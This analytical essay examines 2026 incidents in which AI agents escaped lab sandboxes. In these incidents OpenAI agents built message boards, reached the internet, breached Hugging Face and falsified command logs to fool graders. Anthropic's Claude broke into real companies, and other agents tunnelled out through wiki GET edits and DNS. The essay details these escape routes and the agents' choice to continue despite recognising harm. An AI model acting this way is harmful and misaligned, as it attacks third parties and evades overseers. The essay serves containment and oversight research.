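On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a data file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for a copy. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The login for installing packages also let them write files to the server, so they did not have to break into anything.

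The no-contact and no-memory assumptions both failed here, since a note stayed on the server after the agent that wrote it had stopped. Lampson's 1973 list of leaks already included a file left for someone else to collect.

By 26 May, information in the notes had helped agents find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package server, even though the sandboxes still blocked direct internet traffic. The single-channel assumption had failed, because agents that were supposed to be offline could now act on other people's computers.

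At about the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and noticed some forbidden internet access. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the security alerts in early July did not know about the message board or its significance.

### An alert, an outage and a rebuild

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. ExploitGym is a hacking test that gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. The server was part of the agents' box, and they could now reconfigure it, so the assumption that the box's walls were sound no longer held.

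A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The review-first assumption failed because people looked only after the agents had acted, and the agents continued even after staff had seen some of what they were doing.

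On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. The next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorized, and took the server offline. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild had also erased the notes. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents again reached an outside website, and later that day they set up a new message board.

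The clean-reset assumption had failed, because OpenAI had rebuilt the server but kept using the same model. Most of the agents on the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the internet access were available. No note survived the rebuild, but the training may have taught the model to look for other agents. OpenAI thinks this kind of training experience probably made the idea of a message board more obvious. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent that started the main board spent about seven hours experimenting before it posted its first message and may have worked out the idea for itself.

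### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their containers. One tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then reached the internet through the package server, which it was allowed to use, so it didn't have to break out of the virtual machine.

The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain the company's own credentials and then run commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

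The assumption that output would be small had also failed. The agents posted about 63,000 messages on the main board, in addition to the files they shared. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 175 hours to read them all, longer than the time from the first message to the end of the attack. The damage also extended beyond the systems OpenAI could reset. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but restoring a server could not make its private code secret again.

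### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Its agents were still active inside its research network, and a security tool raised another alert on 19 July. OpenAI's log gives these times for that day, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool reports unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server |
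| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain control of a machine that runs the package server |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents therefore had another five and a half hours after the alert. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different model, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to become administrators again. The no-memory assumption had failed across two models.

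On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had stolen some of them. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The review-first assumption had failed throughout the attack. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

### How many agents took part

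From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them, a few percent, used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

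These counts are probably more reliable than the report's findings about motives. Wijk and colleagues looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But they had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

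OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and did not let the investigators run the internal model. They did not check whether its safeguards worked. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report objected to these "extremely restrictive terms" and called for investigators with real editorial independence. The objection is fair, although OpenAI did provide over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which outsiders rarely see.

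The two reports appear to disagree about how much the agents tampered with the records of their own runs. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. One of these showed an ordinary test command, but the agent had arranged for a different command to run instead.

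All the cases found were small and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, not a person. The transcripts also showed the agents preparing to tamper. Even so, a monitor that judges a run by its recorded commands can reach the wrong conclusion if the agent can change the record.

### Why the agents kept going

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

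(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task may have a solution that nobody has found. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by exploiting the intended flaw. That is more than 22%, perhaps because models had obtained correct flags for some of the impossible tasks in other ways.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text an agent could produce while working on its task. OpenAI gave the agents a range of limits, some far above those in its products. Agents with higher limits had more time both to run out of legitimate ideas and to come across the board, and the finding doesn't show which explains the increase. Either way, a short test would have missed much of the behavior, as happened with the long-running model that got out of its sandbox to post on GitHub.

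The agents also did not need the attack to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Much of their later work was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

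In July, OpenAI described the agents as searching for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled about 60 of them as mainly looking for information about the grader, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' runs. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely, and an agent could easily have been looking for both.

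Some of this behavior had earned rewards during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as one of the training runs that produced the internal model progressed. The overall rate of forbidden communication between agents stayed about level during that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

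The agents also helped one another without reward. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke's one-question reward was meant to leave an oracle with nothing to gain from helping a later one, but the July agents cooperated without such a gain. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on other tasks, and it thinks this habit carried over. Many of the agents that took these risks also believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they were often giving up less than it seemed.

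### Agents that held back

Agents rarely refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another stopped short of using a key that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but continued with other parts of the attack. A third asked on the board whether it might e-mail the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the third dropped it.

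Many others noticed that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Mythos 5 had shown a similar gap between what it recognized and what it did.

A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could give agents a simple way to report a problem or to declare a task impossible. This would give agents an alternative to asking the message board, though it would not stop one determined to cheat.

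### Two claims made with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report says this rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products, naming ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and Codex's in another. The report calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the rates nor the number of runs. The remaining risk is therefore unclear, since a 100-fold drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%.

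Instructions can make a difference, as one added sentence did in AISI's simulation. But OpenAI designed its test after learning exactly what had gone wrong, so a good result shows mainly that its products discourage this failure. It is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

Even a true 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the incident. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. One agent found the 14 login tokens, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. But both built on the work of many others, and seven agents might never have found one another. The effect on the group could therefore have been much larger or smaller than the effect on each agent.

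The comparison also has limited relevance to a laboratory's own tests. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It could still tell the agents more firmly to leave outside systems alone without necessarily hiding what they can do. But a company that tests for dangerous abilities has to plan for agents that ignore such instructions.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Diario TI puts the figure at over 30 hours, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's log, where agents reached an outside website about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. The replay probably counts from a later exit, on the night of 9 July. Someone who knows how the incident ended would naturally start there, but staff on duty would have wanted an alarm at the first exit.

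The monitor may also have had an advantage in the replay that it would not have in a new case. OpenAI writes that it used findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behavior involved. If the current system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on a case used to improve it. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised in July.

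More importantly, staff may not respond quickly to an early alert. A security tool alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and another alert followed on 5 July. A team had noticed the message board and the internet access in May. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The replay cannot show whether one more alert on 9 July would have led staff to stop the tests.

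### The redesign

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. These are stronger than containers alone, but they would not have been enough in July, when two agents took full control of their sandboxes. The network outside a virtual machine therefore has to be secure even when an agent controls everything inside it.

OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. Suppose each layer would let one agent in 1,000 through. With 20,000 agents, a single layer would let out about 20. If two layers failed independently, one agent in a million would get past both, and the chance that any of the 20,000 escaped would be about 2%. But if the same stolen administrator login opened both layers, the second would add almost no protection.

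OpenAI is trying to prevent such a shared failure by making sure sandboxes and compromised services cannot change their own network limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials changed the network settings, which may have exposed part of the research environment to traffic from the internet.

The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out. It has removed the package server from this environment. High-risk runs may use only one service, which supplies stored copies of web content, and only when a task needs it. On 26 May, agents used an earlier version of that service to create files on Hugging Face with other people's login tokens. OpenAI has since restricted the service, but agents still need some things from outside the sandbox, so containment also depends on the security of whatever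 supplies them.

The new response rule deals more directly with what happened on 27 June. Monitors that read the model's reasoning now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would probably have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe enough.

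On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff only later linked that alert to ExploitGym, so they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools that can stop every run of a given test at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers a page. The rule also depends on the monitors, and outside testers later found gaps in what the monitors covered and in the hours when people received alerts.

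The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one part of the new monitoring, which checks the model's internal activity at every token, adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI requires this check for its most capable training runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company presented the new safeguards partly as a response to the Hugging Face breach and partly as preparation for Astra, a model with stronger hacking skills.

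Researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI therefore also plans to stop rewarding agents during training for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and to train them to resist instructions from other agents on unverified channels.

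## Other laboratory incidents and the dispute over what they show

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organizations. In two other cases, OpenAI's agents also got around network limits, although their task was to research questions, not to attack anything. Security specialists disagree about whether better sandboxes would have prevented these incidents.

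### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, a company that builds test environments for AI developers. In each run, they gave Claude an invented scenario and told it to break into another machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines could in fact reach the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had noticed.

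In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this never caused it to stop.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026.

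An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The false statement in the prompt supports this view, because an agent told that everything it can reach is simulated has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. The statement doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic says its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three models in three different situations aren't a controlled comparison.

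The first break-in happened in April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when the company began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions an apparently milder case in which Google's Gemini model attacked some websites.

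### A wiki that readers could edit

OpenAI gave another group of agents access to the live web but tried to stop them from posting. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* explains that the network allowed only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page. On most websites, such a request changes nothing. But DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, ran on 25-year-old software that also accepted edits through GET requests, so the agents could still post there even though the network rule worked as written.

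They used the wiki as a message board and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Reuters. SiliconANGLE reports that they exchanged tips for predicting test questions and escaping the sandbox. One tip exploited a filter that approved traffic by the name of its destination without checking that the traffic was going there.

The first edit was made on 24 May, two days before other OpenAI agents reached the internet through the package server. A moderator noticed the edits in June and began deleting them, and the agents created backup pages. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's own network started browsing the wiki, apparently by hand, and the edits stopped the next day. OpenAI staff therefore probably found the problem about four weeks after the first edit. When the case became public in September, the company did not say when it had learned of it, according to Fortune (2026).

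The public found out because four outside researchers came across the edits in late August. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* explains that the researchers had only the posts to work from, so they had to guess that the agents were OpenAI's, which OpenAI later confirmed. Volunteers then looked for similar traces, and Reuters soon reported them on at least ten more sites. The researchers thought OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and permission to read the web but not to post, though OpenAI had not publicly explained what happened.

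### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI was training the agent in the September case to search for information, and its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, not the live web.

When its searches failed, the agent tried other search engines but could not reach them. It then guessed which public test the question came from, found the test's data in the stored copy and searched that for the answer. Finally, it tried to contact a public chatbot. The web filter blocked the request, but the environment's Domain Name System (DNS) service, which looks up the network addresses of websites, could reach the public internet. The agent got a reply from a chatbot through this service and then sent it 18 more questions.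 Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the web.

This appears to be the September case in which OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The new response rule allows half an hour for the most severe alerts.

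OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. It also abandoned the training of this model, even though the training had already penalized the behavior. Developers cannot rely on penalties during training, but this doesn't show that penalties are useless, because they may need many runs to take effect.

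### Missing boundaries and broken ones

| | Anthropic's hacking tests | OpenAI's wiki case | OpenAI's September run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended limit | No internet | Read the web but don't post | Use only a stored copy of the web |
| What the network allowed | Open internet access | Posting on sites that accept edits through GET requests | DNS traffic to the public internet |
| Who found the breach | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Probably OpenAI; later, independently, outside researchers | OpenAI's monitors |
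| Time until the developer acted | About three months for the earliest case | Probably four weeks | About two and a half hours after a person saw the alert |

Anthropic's network boundary was never in place, so the only barrier was a false statement in the prompt. OpenAI's July agents, by contrast, broke through an actual boundary by using a previously unknown flaw in the package server.

The wiki and September cases fall between these two. OpenAI's filters blocked what their rules covered, but the rules didn't cover every way of sending something. Fred Schneider's warning about incomplete definitions of sending applies here. The agents had to be persistent to use the wiki or the DNS service, but they didn't have to discover a software flaw.

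The later cases were much shorter, possibly because OpenAI's monitoring had improved. But the agents on the wiki were allowed to read the web, so their traffic looked normal, whereas any internet traffic from the September run was suspicious.

### Why the disclosures give no rate

Anthropic found break-ins in six runs, or 0.004% of those it reviewed. In the UK institute's July tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The institute's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but it covers a wider range of actions, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. It also comes from repeated runs of a single test that the institute had deliberately connected to the internet, while Anthropic reviewed a very large number of varied runs.

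Estimating how often an agent misuses an opening requires knowing how many agents had both an opening and a reason to use it. If Claude noticed the open connection and had no other way to reach the flag in only 600 of Anthropic's runs, the six break-ins would be 1% of those runs, rather than 0.004% of all runs. The number of incidents also depends on how people count, since the same events can be counted as six runs, three incidents or one misunderstanding about a network.

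The known cases also don't include everything that happened. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and a company that has never looked may truthfully report none. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, but volunteers can find only agents that left public traces.

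Companies also choose what to publish. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. Somebody at OpenAI had probably seen the wiki by then, but the statement could still have been true because it ruled out only activity at that level. OpenAI later explained that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in research publications, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

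The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases don't add much evidence of a pattern, because they come mainly from the same two companies, which may have had more incidents than others or may just have disclosed more of them.

### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

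Several specialists blame poor sandboxes. In a comment that Willison reproduces, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek says that an openly available model from 2025, with the right harness, could escape in the same way and attack most networks. He thinks the July breakout surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. The blogger Martin Alderson says OpenAI made two basic mistakes in the wiki case: it assumed that agents limited to GET requests could not write to the internet, and it approved a whole Microsoft storage domain, through which the agents got out. He adds that OpenAI may have had reasons it hasn't explained.

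Anthropic's case fits this view best. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists blocking access to arbitrary sites as a mandatory control, and that control would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped. The September case fits this view too. OpenAI now restricts DNS queries to an approved list and has added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent.

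Even the July breakout involved some ordinary mistakes. Green writes that OpenAI rebuilt its package server without fixing a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been publicly known for weeks. According to the chief technology officer of Modal, which rents out sandboxes, the agent used an entrance that a Modal customer had left open to anyone on the internet.

The wiki case is harder to explain as a configuration error alone. Correcting both mistakes that Alderson identifies would not stop an agent that reads the live web from sending information in the addresses it requests, as the shop's agent could in its web searches. Agents that control or find a suitable site could still exchange messages. A stored copy of the web removes this channel. OpenAI used one in September but left the DNS service connected.

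The DNS gap also appeared two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had strong reason to check its networks. Ordinary practice would have closed the gap, but OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies, did not follow that practice in time. Anyone who relies on correct configuration therefore has to plan for configuration errors.

In The Stack, a security practitioner named Keirstead goes further than most in this camp. He asks why OpenAI did not make outgoing traffic from its hacking tests physically impossible, for example with a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. The agents could ask a person or an agent outside to put packages in a read-only folder, instead of fetching the packages themselves. This would have removed both the July message board and the route to the internet. It would also have slowed the tests, and whoever answered the requests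 would have had to refuse suspicious ones.

Keirstead also suggests that nobody was monitoring the sandbox, which the alert of 27 June contradicts.

### What sandbox suppliers propose

Companies that sell sandboxes have an obvious interest in blaming bad ones. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* is by the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for developers and their agents. He argues that the July incident would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and uses a public scoring system to explain what that means. It scores seven layers, including the network, credentials and logging, from 0 to 4:

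- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program inside can ignore the limit.
- 2: software enforces the limit, but an operator could change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can lift it once it is in place.
- 4: the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox at all.

He gives OpenAI's July network a 2, but concedes that OpenAI published too little for him to score most of the environment. His claim that a better sandbox would have changed the outcome is therefore mostly a guess. It also conflicts with the fact that two of the July agents took full control of their virtual machines.

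The score measures how firmly a system enforces a rule, not whether the rule is right. If the kernel had enforced OpenAI's ban on everything but GET requests, the ban might have scored a 3, but the agents could still have edited the wiki. Only a network score of 4, which means no connection at all, would have prevented all the cases. Coder's chief executive points out that the scores also leave out how quickly a person learns of a breach and what happens next. In September, stopping the run was the slowest part.

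Other suppliers recommend different controls. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, which promotes the company's own product, recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions such as outgoing network requests, and describes a 30-second wait as a minor drawback. At that rate, approving the 15,000 edits to DseWiki would have taken 125 hours, not counting the pages that the agents only read. Docker, which also sells sandboxes, warns in *17,600 Actions* that approving every action would defeat much of the value of agents. It suggests controlling reading and writing separately and looking for patterns across many runs. Separate permissions would not have helped with a wiki that lets a read request make an edit, but comparing runs might have revealed thousands of agents visiting the same obscure site.

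CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. It describes an agent that had permission to use a booking service, but nothing prevented the agent from changing other people's reservations. A sandbox would not have stopped that, since the agent was supposed to contact the service.

### Agents that find new flaws

Skeptics about sandboxes argue that a capable agent will eventually find a way out even without mistakes like the ones these companies made. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which a version of GPT-5.6 specialized for hacking repeatedly got out of a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for such an agent, because the VM has too many features to attack, even ones as innocuous as a display.

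This partly fills a gap left by SandboxEscapeBench, which did not test escapes from virtual machines. But the conclusion concerns standard virtual machines, and a virtual machine without the unnecessary features would give an agent less to attack. Trail of Bits sells security work, so it too benefits when customers distrust standard products.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier calls attempts at control futile and wants policy to turn to defense, making likely targets harder to attack. Outside defenses did limit some of the damage. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and a moderator noticed the agents on DseWiki. But two of the organizations Claude broke into didn't notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

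"Futile" is also too strong for the September case. The web filter held, leaving the agent with a slow connection, which it used to send 18 questions to a chatbot. Claude, with an open connection, scanned thousands of computers and broke into a company. The two agents had different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an imperfect boundary can still greatly reduce what an agent can do.

The agents in the table's three cases did not need a new software flaw to get out. The evidence that agents can find such flaws comes from the events of July and from tests such as Trail of Bits'. The three cases instead support the argument that any service an agent can use may do more than its owner intended. People find such openings too. In October, Willison described how researchers at Parameter Labs got out of the sandbox in which ChatGPT displays generated web pages, partly through one of the few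 outside sites that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI has since closed the hole.

A compromise is to keep the useful services but cut their connection to the internet. In a LessWrong thread started by deepy, one contributor proposes replacing the package server with a local copy of the packages that agents are likely to need. An agent would then have to break out of the sandbox and the virtual machine, which the contributor considers much harder than finding a flaw in a connected server. Agents might still exchange messages through the local services, but those messages would stay inside. For training and testing, this is probably the best of the proposals because it doesn't require anyone to foresee every use of an outside service.

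Some people responded by asking whether companies should build such agents so quickly. Astral Codex Ten describes an exchange between Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI, and an OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon. Irving argued that there are good, specific plans for a worldwide slowdown, while Roon doubted that one company slowing down alone would help. They disagreed about what to do while containment remains unreliable, not about whether a sandbox can reliably contain an agent.

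### From test agents to personal agents

Green, a cryptographer who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, considers what could happen outside the laboratories. He compares agents that pass instructions to one another with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Willison quotes him as saying that a worm made of agents needs a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the text on.

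OpenAI's alignment team has shown that models will spread self-copying prompt injections, although Green says nobody has yet seen one outside a test. The July agents acted on instructions that others had left on the package server. Green asks readers to imagine the same thing happening to personal agents such as Meta's Muse through e-mail, Slack or shared documents.

One weakness of the comparison is that the July agents mostly ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so each had some reason to take an interest in the others' notes. A stranger's personal agent has a different owner and different work, and its developer may have trained it to ignore instructions in e-mails. But people send it messages all day, so it doesn't have to discover a hidden message board to receive them.

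OpenAI could replace the package server in its tests with local copies, but an agent that manages someone's e-mail has to receive text from strangers and send text to other people. A stronger virtual machine would not block a harmful message that the agent is allowed to send. The agent's owner can require approval for some messages, and the developer can check incoming text for instructions.
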